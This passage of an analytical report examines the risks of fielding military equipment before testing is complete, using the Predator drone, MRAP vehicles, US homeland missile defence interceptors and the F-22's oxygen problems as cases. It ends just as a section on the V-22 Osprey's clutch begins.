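Rain hampered the drone, and radio messages relayed through it were unreliable. Test conditions contributed to the poor result. A commander had barred flights with the new de-icing wings after the programme office discovered an unsafe flight profile, so crews could not fly the aircraft through cloud. Weather and limits on the test range cut the flying to nearly half the planned hours. But assessments between 1995 and 2000 had already identified many of the faults, and the developers had not corrected them.

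The Air Force's own testers saw the same faults but still called the Predator effective, with limitations. The testing office had judged it against every mission in the requirements document, including search and rescue and continuous coverage, whereas commanders in the field gave it only the tasks it could do. AccessWDUN, a news site, reported that users coped partly by keeping it on the ground unless the weather was perfect. The 75 per cent mark was an absolute standard, but a drone that achieved 60 per cent was still valuable to a commander with no other source of continuous video.

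### Losses over Afghanistan and afterwards

The Predator was already flying against the Taliban when the finding became public, according to Inside Defense's *Predator UAV given poor review*. The Air Force had been using the drone for years, so the war did not cause its early fielding, though it made the drone's faults easier to tolerate.

By early 2002 the Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators, most of them over enemy territory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. Pictures from 25,000 feet could be too poor to use, so crews sometimes flew as low as 10,000 feet, where the drones were easy targets.

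In the five years to September 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, or about one for every 350 flights of 20 hours, compared with 3.0 per 100,000 for the U-2 spy plane. By fiscal 2011, the Air Force's large drones together had 3.8 serious accidents per 100,000 hours, fewer than the F-16 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. The Predator's larger successor, the Reaper, had four serious accidents in 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017, or about 1.4 per 100,000. These figures cover different aircraft and count accidents differently, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

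An Air Force safety engineer attributed the improvement to redesign, while Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) attributed it to operators' growing experience. Either way, much of the improvement came after fielding, and operators could not have gained that experience in a short test.

The Air Force could accept the risks of learning this way because the Predator carried no crew. A Pentagon briefing published by FAS described such drones as "attritable", meaning that a force can accept losing some, especially when the alternative is losing an aircrew. A Predator cost less than $3.5 million in 1998, so 20 of them would have cost less than $70 million.

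This reasoning is much weaker for an armed drone. If the crew of a reconnaissance drone misidentifies a building, an analyst may still catch the mistake, but a missile fired at the wrong building kills the people inside. When the Air Force was adding Hellfire missiles to the Predator in 2001, it called the work experimental and gave the testing office neither test results nor a plan for buying the capability.

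### Bombs under a flat floor

Improvised explosive devices, the homemade bombs that insurgents planted along roads, caused about 75 per cent of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan as of July 2008. Most troops drove Humvees, light vehicles whose low, flat floors took the full force of a blast from below. An MRAP has a high, V-shaped armoured hull that deflects the blast to the sides.

Bombs that explode beneath vehicles, and hulls that protect against them, were both already known. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) reports that mines caused 70 per cent of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60 per cent in Somalia. A 1994 Army report called the Humvee a death trap if it hit an anti-tank mine, even with extra armour. Rhodesia and South Africa had developed vehicles with V-shaped hulls decades earlier,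 which had cut mine injuries by 60 to 70 per cent and almost eliminated deaths. Nevertheless, in 2001 the Army ended an effort to buy a small number of mine-protected vehicles.

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 MRAPs through the Marine Corps' fast-track process for urgent needs, in which a working group proposes a course of action and a council of senior officers decides whether to buy. The group discussed the trucks' cost, how hard they would be to maintain and whether they suited a force meant to deploy quickly. In June the commandant of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured model already in production. Staff stopped processing the MRAP request in August, although the commandant later said he had not meant to rule MRAPs out.

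The general who signed the request told auditors that the armoured Humvee had met the threat at the time and he had expected MRAPs within two to five years. But in his request he had described the need as immediate and given it top priority. The inspector general found no criminal negligence, but concluded that the armoured Humvee did not adequately protect Marines from bombs underneath it. Insurgents responded to the better-armoured Humvees by planting more of these bombs in the summer of 2006.

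Procurement staff drew up a plan in November 2004 to start fielding MRAPs by March 2006, but the eventual programme made its first deliveries in February 2007. Enemy bombs created the need for the vehicles, while an existing production line and the service's own procedures caused much of the delay. The Pentagon opened a joint route for life-threatening needs in July 2005, and commanders used it in 2006 to request 1,185 vehicles. In 2008 the Marine Corps told its staff to send every urgent request to the council for a decision, so that none could lapse in a working group.

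### Testing during the surge

In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's most important purchase and gave it priority for scarce materials. The requirement was relative to the enemy's weapons, since the truck had to protect its crew against mines, roadside bombs, small arms and rocket-propelled grenades. Officials kept other requirements to a minimum.

GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes how the Pentagon overlapped testing and production. The Pentagon gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four trucks from each for the first tests. One company could not deliver in time and another's trucks failed to meet the minimum requirements, so both lost their contracts. Testing began in March 2007 with basic driving and blast protection. Later phases added stronger threats, radios and endurance runs of 12,000 miles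 per vehicle.

Companies delivered 64 MRAPs in May 2007 and 1,189 in December. The Pentagon had ordered thousands before operational testing began late that year, and it had received 9,121 by May 2008, when the tests were still unfinished. The Army's evaluators eventually rated every model survivable, and rated them all effective and suitable "with limitations".

This was less risky than the Sergeant York, which also used proven parts but combined them in an untried weapon. The MRAPs were complete vehicles based on established designs, and Marines had used a few similar ones in Iraq since October 2004. The Pentagon also tested crew protection, its reason for buying the trucks, before placing the largest orders.

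The MRAP programme was slow for an urgent need. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that the first contract came 21 months after the first request, and that the first units were ready after about 33 months. The Pentagon's 2026 timetable allows one year for a first capability in an ongoing conflict.

### Rollovers and other hazards

GAO found shortcomings in the reliability, handling and safety of every company's trucks. It left out the details because they were classified, so its report does not show how often trucks overturned or which official accepted the risk. In *Vehicles that protect the troops*, a critical newspaper column, McGivern mentions that the trucks tend to roll over and collapse bridges, but gives no figures.

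The Pentagon handled the shortcomings by changing designs, modifying finished trucks and restricting how troops used them. In a survey of more than 300 soldiers, users were satisfied overall. They thought the trucks suited supply convoys and route clearance, but not narrow city streets or long drives off-road. Avoiding bad ground would have reduced the risk of rollovers, but it would also have made routes easier for insurgents to predict.

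Buying early also wasted some money. The Pentagon ordered 110 trucks from two companies before tests revealed problems that kept them from being fielded. Those trucks were less than 1 per cent of the 14,173 ordered by mid-2008. Changes to the other designs could have required refitting thousands of trucks already delivered.

### How many lives the MRAP saved

The Pentagon's highest estimate was that MRAPs had saved up to 40,000 lives. *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports that an unnamed defence official later admitted this was too high. Breaking Defense (2012) reported that Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, said troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in Humvees. That can't be literally true, because most troops in Humvees survived explosions. Carter may have meant that the risk of death was one-fourteenth as high.

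Counting casualties attack by attack gives more plausible figures. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* reports that 6 per cent of troops were killed or injured in MRAPs, 15 per cent in Abrams tanks and 22 per cent in armoured Humvees. This makes an MRAP almost four times as safe as a Humvee, close to the inspector general's estimate of four to five times. But nobody assigned the vehicles at random, so they may have travelled different roads and encountered different bombs.

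In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan asked instead whether fewer soldiers died after the Army changed its vehicles. They used restricted military data and controlled for troop levels, combat activity and other vehicles. The Army began replacing light vehicles with medium ones, such as the armoured Humvee, in late 2005, and medium vehicles with heavy ones, such as the MRAP, in late 2007.

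On the preferred estimates, medium armour saved lives at an acceptable cost, though not in administrative and support units. A 2012 essay quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* put the benefit for infantry at one life saved for every seven medium vehicles, or $1 million to $2 million per life. MRAPs cost $600,000 each, about three times as much as medium vehicles, and saved no more lives.

The claim of 40,000 lives saved looks implausible beside these results. It comes to about 1.5 lives for each of the 27,000 MRAPs eventually built, ten times the economists' figure for a medium vehicle in the infantry. The economists treated $7.5 million per life saved as the limit of good value, and by that standard the $45 billion programme needed to save at least 6,000 lives.

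INSS's *Tell-Tale MRAPs* objects that the study counted only deaths and ignored wounded soldiers, which matters because a truck can prevent many serious injuries without changing the number of deaths much. Franz Gayl, a civilian official who had accused the Marine Corps of mismanaging the 2005 request, argued that researchers should examine casualty reports attack by attack. The economists answered that this method ignores substitution. For example, if insurgents bomb other vehicles because MRAPs are too tough, casualties per attack on MRAPs look low while total deaths stay the same.

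Both sets of results could be right, because an MRAP probably protected its occupants better than a Humvee in a given explosion but had little measurable effect on total deaths. The economists suggested that MRAPs arrived when bomb attacks were already declining, often went to units that saw little heavy fighting, and were so bulky that some units did not want to use them. If timing was the main reason, the disappointing result is partly due to the delay, because the same trucks would have encountered more bombs in 2006.

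The evidence that delay led to deaths is firmer for the medium vehicles. At one life saved for every seven vehicles, an infantry force that went without 700 of them would have lost about 100 more soldiers. This also makes the commandant's choice in 2005 look better than the inspector general's report suggests, since he chose the armour available soonest. CBS News reported a claim that sending MRAPs after the first request could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries. That claim depends on how much more protection MRAPs gave than the armoured Humvee, which the economists dispute.

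### When early fielding was worth the risk

Fielding the MRAP early was easier to defend than buying the Sergeant York before it was tested, because troops were already being harmed. To apply the break-even rule, commanders in Iraq could estimate the harm from waiting using recent casualties, while the Army in 1982 had to base its estimate on a hypothetical Soviet attack. The Predator's benefit was real but harder to measure.

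Both programmes also had a fallback. Troops could still take an armoured Humvee where an MRAP was too heavy, and a commander could leave a Predator on the ground in bad weather.

Users could report MRAP faults quickly because the early contracts provided one company representative for every ten vehicles. With thousands of trucks in daily use, a weak axle soon shows up, but a fault that occurs once in a million uses is much less likely to. The MRAP is therefore a poor precedent for the early fielding of a warhead, or of software that fails only in rare conditions.

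The MRAP's faults mostly endangered the people it protected. A soldier could accept a higher rollover risk in return for a lower risk from bombs, but civilians near an armed drone's target get no such benefit from its early use.

Many other programmes were buying equipment before testing was complete. In its review of fiscal 2004, DOT&E warned that buying early made repairs more expensive and left troops unsure what their equipment could do. It sent Congress full reports on 14 systems that year, of which seven were unsuitable and two were ineffective. Few programmes could have copied the MRAP's remedies in full. In testimony, GAO credited much of the MRAP's success to emergency funding and to its status as the Pentagon's top priority, which only one programme can have at a time.

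## US homeland missile defence, deployed before operational testing

The United States has kept interceptors deployed since 2004 as part of Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), a system for stopping a small number of long-range missiles from North Korea or Iran. It put the first ones in silos more than a year before flying one built the same way. Because the interceptors stay in their silos unless there is a nuclear attack, they get none of the daily use that exposed the MRAP's faults. If one misses, the warhead may destroy a city, so evidence that the interceptors work is also evidence about safety.

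### From launch to collision

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012), one of a series of yearly reviews with that title, describes how the system should work. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. Radars on land and at sea then track everything the missile releases and try to distinguish the warhead from spent motors, decoys and debris. When the warhead's path is clear enough, a crew launches an interceptor, a rocket booster carrying a kill vehicle. The booster flies towards a predicted meeting point above the atmosphere and releases the kill vehicle, which finds the warhead with its own sensors, steers with small thrusters and destroys it by colliding with it. The two can approach each other at 10 kilometres a second, covering the last ten metres in a thousandth of a second.

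### A date instead of a pass mark

In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deploying interceptors in 2004. GAO's 2006 review, *Defense Acquisitions*, identifies the order as National Security Presidential Directive-23 and reports that the first stage was to give some protection by December 2005 against attacks from North Korea and the Middle East. The threat was a forecast, as North Korea did not fly a missile of intercontinental range until July 2017.

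A normal programme fields a weapon once it meets its requirements. Under the "capability-based" approach, the new Missile Defense Agency would instead field whatever capability the technology could provide by the deadline and improve it in two-year blocks. The threat from North Korea was the reason for the programme and its urgency, but the interceptors went into their silos according to the deadline, not a required level of performance. The approach therefore fits neither a relative-advantage requirement nor an absolute standard.

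This was a reasonable response to an uncertain threat, as Patriot's trouble with Iraq's altered missiles had shown. But without a pass mark, no test result could show that the system was unfit to deploy.

The defense secretary also gave the agency "exceptional flexibility" (GAO, *Missile Defense*, 2014) over requirements and management so that it could meet the president's deadline. Its programmes stayed outside the Pentagon's normal procurement process until they were mature enough to hand over to one of the services. This postponed the legal requirements for an approved baseline for cost, schedule and performance, an independent cost estimate, and a report to Congress when unit costs rise sharply. In a law for fiscal 2008, Congress ordered the agency to set baselines, and the first ones appeared in 2010. In 2014 GAO still found the cost estimates behind them unreliable.

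The law also makes full production wait for the operational testing office's report. According to critical testimony in *What are the Prospects, What are the Costs?*, a congressional hearing on missile defence, the agency got round this by calling the interceptors "fielded" instead of "deployed" and describing them as "test assets". The term "test assets" had some basis, since the agency had named the first version the Test Bed kill vehicle, but commanders were also counting on these interceptors to defend the country.

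### Interceptors in silos before their first flights

The agency had little of the reliability data it would normally collect before fielding a weapon. Its director told Congress in 2011 that the interceptors were "more akin to prototypes than production representative missiles". The kill vehicle's designers had concentrated on making it work and given too little thought to how a factory would build it. Engineers kept changing the design during production, so interceptors of the same version differed from one another. In a 2008 briefing the agency acknowledged that fielding during development had led to very risky decisions about schedule, quality and cost.

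The first interceptor of the deployed type flew on 12 December 2005, according to *GMD Flight Tests of Operationally-Configured Interceptors* (2012) on the blog Mostly Missile Defense. George Lewis, whose blog it is, had earlier studied the television footage of Patriot.

In 2004 the agency also approved production of a second version, the CE-II, before it had finished developing the first, the CE-I, or flown any of the new parts. The CE-II was mainly meant to replace obsolete components, so the North Korean threat does not directly explain this decision. The new components changed how the kill vehicle performed, which made the CE-II harder to engineer than a simple change of parts. CE-II interceptors began entering silos in October 2008, 15 months before their first flight test, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *The Real Reasons for the GMD Testing Delays and Problems* (2013).

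### The intercept record

The results up to 2014 come from GAO's 2015 report *Missile Defense*. The table leaves out a May 2007 test that ended when the target missile failed.

| Date | Interceptor and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | CE-I | Glancing hit |
| September 2007 | CE-I | Intercept |
| December 2008 | CE-I | Intercept |
| January 2010 | First CE-II, longer-range target | Miss |
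| December 2010 | CE-II, repeat of the January test | Miss |
| July 2013 | Upgraded CE-I, longer-range target | Miss |
| June 2014 | CE-II with a redesigned guidance part | Intercept |
| May 2017 | Improved CE-II, intercontinental-range target | Intercept |
| March 2019 | Two interceptors fired at one intercontinental-range target | Intercept |
| December 2023 | Upgraded interceptor, intermediate-range target with countermeasures | Intercept |

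Critics and the Pentagon disagree about whether the glancing hit was a success. Michael Gilmore, who then directed the operational testing office, called it a hit but not a kill. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* therefore counted eight successes in 17 attempts since testing began in 1999, one fewer than the Pentagon counted. If the 2019 test counts as one attempt, the three later intercepts raise the total to 11 successes in 20 attempts (55 per cent) by the critics' count, or 12 (60 per cent) by the Pentagon's.

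The record since deployment is a little worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis of the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test FTG-15* (2018) counts four successes in ten intercept attempts between December 2004 and May 2017. The next two attempts succeeded, bringing the total to six in twelve.

The Missile Defense Agency has published a much higher success rate of 82 per cent, or 92 of 112 attempts. That total combines GMD with shorter-range systems such as Patriot and THAAD, which have far better records and account for most of the attempts.

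The tests were also carefully scripted and much less demanding than a real attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$40-billion missile defense system proves unreliable* (2014). Later tests were harder. In a 2019 test, crews fired two interceptors at one target for the first time, as they might in war. The agency had originally planned such a test for early fiscal 2009. In the December 2023 test, the target released countermeasures, which The War Zone could not identify in *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked*.

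Four successes in a row since 2014 are encouraging, but by the formula for tests without failures, they show with 90 per cent confidence only that the system works at least 56 per cent of the time. Showing 90 per cent reliability at the same confidence level would take 22 straight successes, which would cost about $5.3 billion at the 2010 price of about $240 million per test.

The agency therefore relies on computer simulations to judge how well its defences would work, but simulations need flight data too. By 2012 it had collected only 15 per cent of the critical measurements it needed for models of its whole missile defence system. Failed and postponed flights had supplied less data than it expected.

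### Two failures in 2010

On 31 January 2010 the first CE-II to fly missed its target. Investigators found that workers had assembled the kill vehicle without a lockwire, which stops a fastener from coming loose. A large sea-based radar had also malfunctioned. The contractor changed its assembly procedures, and the agency kept putting CE-IIs into silos. The missing wire explained the miss, but no flight test had yet shown whether the design worked.

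In December the agency repeated the test. The kill vehicle reached the target area and picked out the right object but missed again. This time the director stopped deliveries. The agency had received 12 CE-IIs and used two in the tests. The other ten were in silos and made up a third of the country's 30 deployed interceptors.

The second fault was much harder to find. Engineers could not reproduce the conditions of the kill vehicle's flight in space in a laboratory, so they had to develop new instruments and run more than 50 tests of individual parts. The investigation lasted throughout fiscal 2011, which ended that September. Investigators traced the failure to the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that senses the kill vehicle's motion, and concluded that the CE-II design did not work as intended.

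A redesigned unit flew successfully in January 2013 in a test without a target. Further ground tests showed that only a third of the redesigned units were usable, and engineers had to change the hardware and software again. The CE-II hit a target in June 2014, three and a half years after the second failure and more than five years after the first CE-II went into a silo.

### The failure of July 2013

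In July 2013 the agency tested the older CE-I for the first time in nearly five years, to check its upgrades against a more difficult target, and the interceptor missed. Both deployed versions had now failed their latest test. About 20 of the interceptors in silos were CE-Is.

In April 2014 GAO reported that the cause was still unknown. Investigators suspected a part used in both versions, and their review was still open in May, according to Defense One's *West Coast Missile Defense System Remains on Hold* (2014). GAO recommended testing the CE-I again because commanders would not otherwise know what the upgraded interceptor could do, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation.

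Four months before the failure, the defense secretary had ordered 14 more interceptors by the end of 2017, in response to a growing threat from Iran and North Korea. The agency put new production ahead of repairs so that it could reach the new total of 44 and offset the cost of the CE-II's problems. It planned to finish repairing the CE-IIs in silos in fiscal 2016 and not to start on the CE-Is until fiscal 2018. It had no plan to replace the CE-II's steering thrusters, which had known problems. GAO warned that the deployed interceptors could fail in the same ways as the test interceptors had.

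The evidence that a rival's threat reduced the safety margin is more direct here than in most programmes. Officials raised the target number of interceptors in response to the threat, and the agency postponed repairs to reach that target, though the same GAO report also gives the cost of the earlier failures as a reason.

The agency told GAO that crews could compensate for some failures by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting and they fail independently, firing four gives a 94 per cent chance of stopping the warhead. At four per warhead, a force of 44 interceptors could engage only 11 warheads.

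The 2010 tests cast doubt on the assumption that interceptors fail independently, because every CE-II had the same guidance design. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a shared fault makes every interceptor miss, and that each otherwise hits 62.5 per cent of the time. Each interceptor's overall chance of hitting is still 50 per cent, but four shots now succeed only 78 per cent of the time. The chance of success cannot rise above 80 per cent, however many interceptors the crew fires.

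The agency was less cautious with the SM-3 Block IB, a shorter-range interceptor that the Navy fires from ships. One failed in September 2011. GAO recommended that the Pentagon report the cause before committing to more purchases, but the Pentagon refused to make purchases depend on that report. Another failed in September 2013, and GAO linked both failures to the same rocket motor. The agency had permission to buy 52 more interceptors in fiscal 2014, although the second investigation was unfinished. Officials pointed to three successful intercepts in a row and called the redesign of the motor low-risk. They did not plan to flight-test the redesigned motor before full production.

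### What concurrency cost

Concurrency means producing or fielding a system while it is still being developed and tested. GAO accepts a little concurrency as normal, but thinks that a lot of it forces officials to commit money before they know whether a weapon works, and then creates pressure to keep the factory busy. After the December 2010 failure, the Missile Defense Agency let its contractor keep building parts unrelated to the fault and told it to upgrade five older interceptors to keep the production line going.

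By February 2012 the agency had spent or committed these sums to show that the CE-II worked:

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| First intercept test, January 2010 | 236 |
| Second intercept test, December 2010 | 240 |
| Flight without an intercept | 141 |
| Third intercept test | 269 |
| Failure reviews | 91 |
| Total, as rounded by GAO | 976 |

By 2015 the total had reached $1.981 billion, including repairs to interceptors already in silos. A programme official had estimated in 2012 that repairing the ten CE-IIs would cost about $18 million each, or $180 million. Refurbishing a CE-I would cost $14 million to $24 million.

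Concurrency caused only part of this. The CE-II's guidance unit had a design fault, and the agency would have needed a failure review, a redesign and more flights even if it had built only test models first. Repairing the ten CE-IIs was estimated to cost less than one flight test. The stronger objection to concurrency is that for more than five years commanders had interceptors on duty whose design had never worked in a test.

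### Whether a limited shield was better than none

Supporters of early deployment can point out that an interceptor in a silo endangers almost nobody, whereas the imaginary coastal missile could kill its own crew. An unreliable interceptor mainly wastes money unless an attack comes, and if one does, even a 30 per cent chance of stopping a nuclear warhead is worth a great deal. After the intercept in May 2017, Jim Syring, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, called the system "a capable, credible deterrent against a very real threat" in an agency press release. North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile five weeks later, when a country that had waited for complete testing would have had no defence.

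Critics reply that leaders may trust the shield too much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense* warns of overconfidence and says defences encourage adversaries to build more nuclear weapons. A shield that stops 30 per cent of attacks does more harm than good if it raises the likelihood of an attack by more than 43 per cent, because 70 per cent of attacks still get through (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Nobody has measured whether GMD has made American leaders bolder. The risk would be smaller if they knew how often the system fails, which is a reason to test it and report the results frankly.

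Supporters also argued that deployment would create a test bed, a working system on which engineers could try improvements. To some extent it did, since the agency planned to take older interceptors out of service and refurbish them for flight tests. But it went almost five years without attempting an intercept with a CE-I, and in 2011 it had to deliver a second fire control system to Alaska so that it could run tests while the first stayed on duty. Testing also competed for money with new interceptors and repairs.

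The case for a small deployment in 2004 is fairly good, since the alternative was no defence at all. Deploying the CE-II before it had hit a target in a test is much harder to justify, because CE-Is were already on duty when the first CE-IIs went into silos and the agency could have waited.

### The next interceptor

After the 2013 failure, Gilmore advised the agency to consider redesigning the kill vehicle to make it more robust, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed buying 14 more of the existing type. The agency had already begun work on a Redesigned Kill Vehicle, the seventh major attempt to fix or improve the original 1990s prototype. The agency's director promised the Senate in 2014 that it would not bypass sound procurement practice this time.

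The programme nevertheless tried to speed up after Congress passed extra missile defence funding for fiscal 2018. It then missed its cost and schedule targets, and Defense Daily's *GAO Details RKV Issues Add $600 Million In Cost* reported that design problems would add almost $600 million. The Pentagon stopped work in May 2019 and cancelled the project that August. By then the estimated cost had more than tripled and the schedule had slipped by over four years. According to Defense Daily, GAO found that the agency and its contractors had not adequately addressed technical risks despite many warnings from experts. The worst problem was the use of commercial parts and of components from another interceptor, an approach that the Sergeant York's designers had also expected to save time.

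The replacement is an entirely new missile, the Next Generation Interceptor. Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says* (2024) reported that the agency wanted to field it by 2028, while Congress was pushing for an earlier date and contractors had offered the first interceptors in the last quarter of fiscal 2027. The agency again planned to overlap design and production, this time to begin flight tests sooner. This is easier to defend than the CE-II plan if the early interceptors are used for testing, but the agency will repeat its earlier mistake if it puts them in silos first.

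### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome. That May, he said it should be fully operational before his term ended. As in 2002, a president set the date before engineers had shown what the system could do. Golden Dome is to combine existing weapons with new sensors and interceptors, some of them in space. The Pentagon has not published the design, so outsiders cannot tell what level of performance it must reach.

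Golden Dome's first two large tests took place by August 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said they were designed to check software and new links between sensors and weapons over the longest distances the military had ever tried (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Mullick (2026) reported in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* that the two companies had also completed ground tests.

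Testing the command software early makes sense, because a shield made of many separate weapons depends on it. In September 2013, a test of several American missile defences together hit both targets but revealed faults in the networks connecting the defences. Gibson said the programme's aim was to "learn where failure is so we can build to success", and invited companies without contracts to watch. Independent scrutiny may be harder to get, because the operational testing office lost much of its staff in 2025.

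Gibson promised bigger and more complex tests over the following year, but only if they were funded. Most of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for Golden Dome depended on Congress passing a separate spending package. The official estimate for all of Golden Dome was $180 billion, while independent estimates exceeded $1 trillion.

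## Unexplained faults in the F-22 and the V-22

An aircraft with an unexplained fault endangers its crew on every flight, whereas a suspect interceptor can sit in its silo without endangering anyone nearby. In 2011 the U.S. Air Force grounded its F-22 fighters for more than four months because pilots kept showing symptoms of oxygen shortage, then resumed flights before anyone had found the cause. The V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft with tilting rotors, flew for more than a decade with a clutch fault that engineers did not fully understand. The Air Force bought the F-22 to defeat any rival fighter, but no rival's aircraft could serve as a benchmark for the V-22 because it is the only military tiltrotor in service.

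### How the F-22 lost its back-up oxygen

The F-22 routinely flies above 50,000 feet, where the Air Force had normally required full pressure suits. F-22 pilots wear only a partial suit, with a vest that inflates to help them breathe. Their oxygen comes from a generator that takes air from the engine and removes most of the nitrogen. According to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Aircraft Oxygen Generation* (2012), the F-22 was the only aircraft with such a generator that had neither a back-up supply nor a reserve tank. If the generator stopped, the pilot had to find and pull a ring on the seat to start an emergency supply, which lasted 5 to 20 minutes at the F-22's usual altitudes.

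The F-22's design originally included a back-up oxygen supply. When the aircraft entered full development, it was too heavy to meet its requirements, so a design team removed the back-up, reasoning that the emergency supply would be enough. A second team removed a bypass that would have kept air flowing to the oxygen generator if the cooling system shut down. The two teams did not coordinate properly, and nobody had classified the oxygen equipment as safety-critical.

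Performance requirements therefore left the F-22 without a safety device, though the board does not say which requirement the extra weight threatened. Budget cuts also contributed. The programme office shrank from 350 authorised posts in 1992 to 180, and the Air Force lost many of its specialists in how flying affects the body. These losses may explain why nobody noticed the combined effect of the two decisions.

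### The incidents and the crash

F-22 pilots reported six incidents of dizziness and similar symptoms between 2003 and April 2008, and 12 more by January 2011, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *F-22 Pilot Physiological Issues* (2012). Up to May 2011, the F-22 had 13 incidents of apparent oxygen shortage per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 7.5 for the F-16 and 1.8 for the F-15E. Investigators could usually trace the incidents in other aircraft to a fault such as a badly routed hose, but most of the F-22's had no known cause.

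On 16 November 2010 an F-22 crashed at night in Alaska, killing Captain Jeff Haney. After a sensor detected overheating in the ducts that carry engine air, the aircraft shut off the air, which stopped the oxygen generator. Haney made no deliberate control inputs for 39 seconds, then pulled up hard three seconds before hitting the ground. The Air Force's accident board concluded that Haney had concentrated on starting the emergency oxygen, stopped checking the instruments and become disoriented. It found that the crash happened because he did not recover from the dive in time.

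The DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of the USAF Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AIB) Report* (2013) found that the evidence did not support this conclusion to the standard Air Force rules require. The accident board believed Haney's mask was sealed throughout, but it had only the right-hand fitting from the helmet, and Haney could have unhooked the left side. The board had barely analysed whether he ran short of oxygen or lost consciousness, and 60 of the 109 references in its report were wrong or led to the wrong material. The inspector general's team also watched a qualified F-22 pilot handle the same malfunction in a simulator, checking the instruments or the horizon at least every seven seconds.

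The Air Force stood by its board, arguing that a pilot who had been breathing almost pure oxygen could hold his breath for longer than the 69 seconds in question. The inspector general replied that Haney probably discovered the loss of oxygen only after breathing out, and that a person with empty lungs may start to think less clearly in under a minute. The inspector general did not propose another cause.

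The Scientific Advisory Board excluded the crash from its study of the unexplained incidents because the flight recorder showed that the oxygen system had not caused it. Even so, if the accident board was right, the deleted back-up would have done automatically what Haney was trying to do by hand when he died.

### Flying again without a cause

In January 2011 the Air Force limited the F-22 to 25,000 feet and told pilots to select maximum oxygen, but the incidents became more frequent. After two in Alaska in May, the Air Force grounded the fleet. Incidents had occurred on fewer than one flight in 1,000, but General Charles Lyon, who later led the investigation, told Congress that the uncertainty was more than the service would accept.

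The Scientific Advisory Board considered two explanations: that pilots were getting too little oxygen, or that something toxic was getting into it. It could confirm neither. The Air Force nevertheless resumed flying on 21 September 2011, with these conditions:

- mechanics inspected the oxygen equipment, once at the start and then at intervals
- pilots wore meters that measured the oxygen in their blood, and breathed through an added filter
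- doctors took blood samples and tested pilots' lungs for later comparison
- pilots and mechanics trained for incidents, and teams collected samples after each one.

It also allowed flights above 50,000 feet again. The board said the aim was to protect the crews while continuing to gather data. Investigators had good reason to want the whole fleet flying, because at 13 incidents per 100,000 hours a fault appears about once in 7,700 hours. A single test aircraft flying 300 hours a year would need about 25 years to encounter one. But flying the whole fleet also meant using ordinary pilots to search for the fault.

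By March 2012 pilots had reported 11 more unexplained incidents in roughly 12,000 flight hours. That is about 90 per 100,000 hours, seven times the rate before the grounding. Pilots now had blood-oxygen meters and orders to report every symptom, so they would report more anyway. In at least three cases, though, the meter confirmed that the pilot's blood oxygen had fallen.

Some of the precautions taken before the cause was known had made breathing harder. The Pentagon announced in July 2012 that the air was clean but the pilots had been getting too little of it. A faulty valve let the vest inflate when it should not have, which restricted breathing, and the new filter, added as a precaution, reduced the flow further. NASA engineers who reviewed the investigation agreed, and listed high oxygen concentrations at lower altitudes as another factor. Pilots had been ordered to use maximum oxygen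 as a precaution, but breathing nearly pure oxygen can make small air sacs in the lungs collapse, which causes a cough.

The NASA team also warned of "normalization of deviance", because pilots had come to see laboured breathing and the "Raptor cough" as part of flying the F-22. Pilots don't report symptoms they think are normal, so the official rate before 2011 was probably too low.

Some members of Congress doubted the explanation. Representative Jackie Speier pointed out that ground crew had reported similar symptoms, which the vest could not explain. Roscoe Bartlett, the subcommittee's chairman and a former Navy physiologist, noted that a worried pilot breathes faster, which produces almost the same symptoms as a lack of oxygen. All the incidents had occurred at two of the F-22's eight bases. Lyon accepted that human factors at those bases had contributed.

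The best evidence for the Air Force's explanation was that the F-22 fleet flew more than 13,000 hours between March and September 2012 without an unexplained incident. At the previous winter's rate there would have been about 12, so something had clearly improved. But by the three-divided-by-n rule for trials without failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below 23 per 100,000 hours, which is higher than the rate before the grounding. The aircraft was also flying under a temporary limit of 44,000 feet by the time of the hearing. The Air Force planned to replace the vest's valve by the end of 2012 and to give every F-22 an automatic back-up oxygen supply by mid-2014. The back-up would give the pilot air no matter why the generator had stopped, so it was useful even if the explanation was wrong.

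### The V-22's slipping clutch

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Each of its two engines drives a rotor through a gearbox. The clutch is in the input quill assembly, the part that connects the engine to the gearbox.

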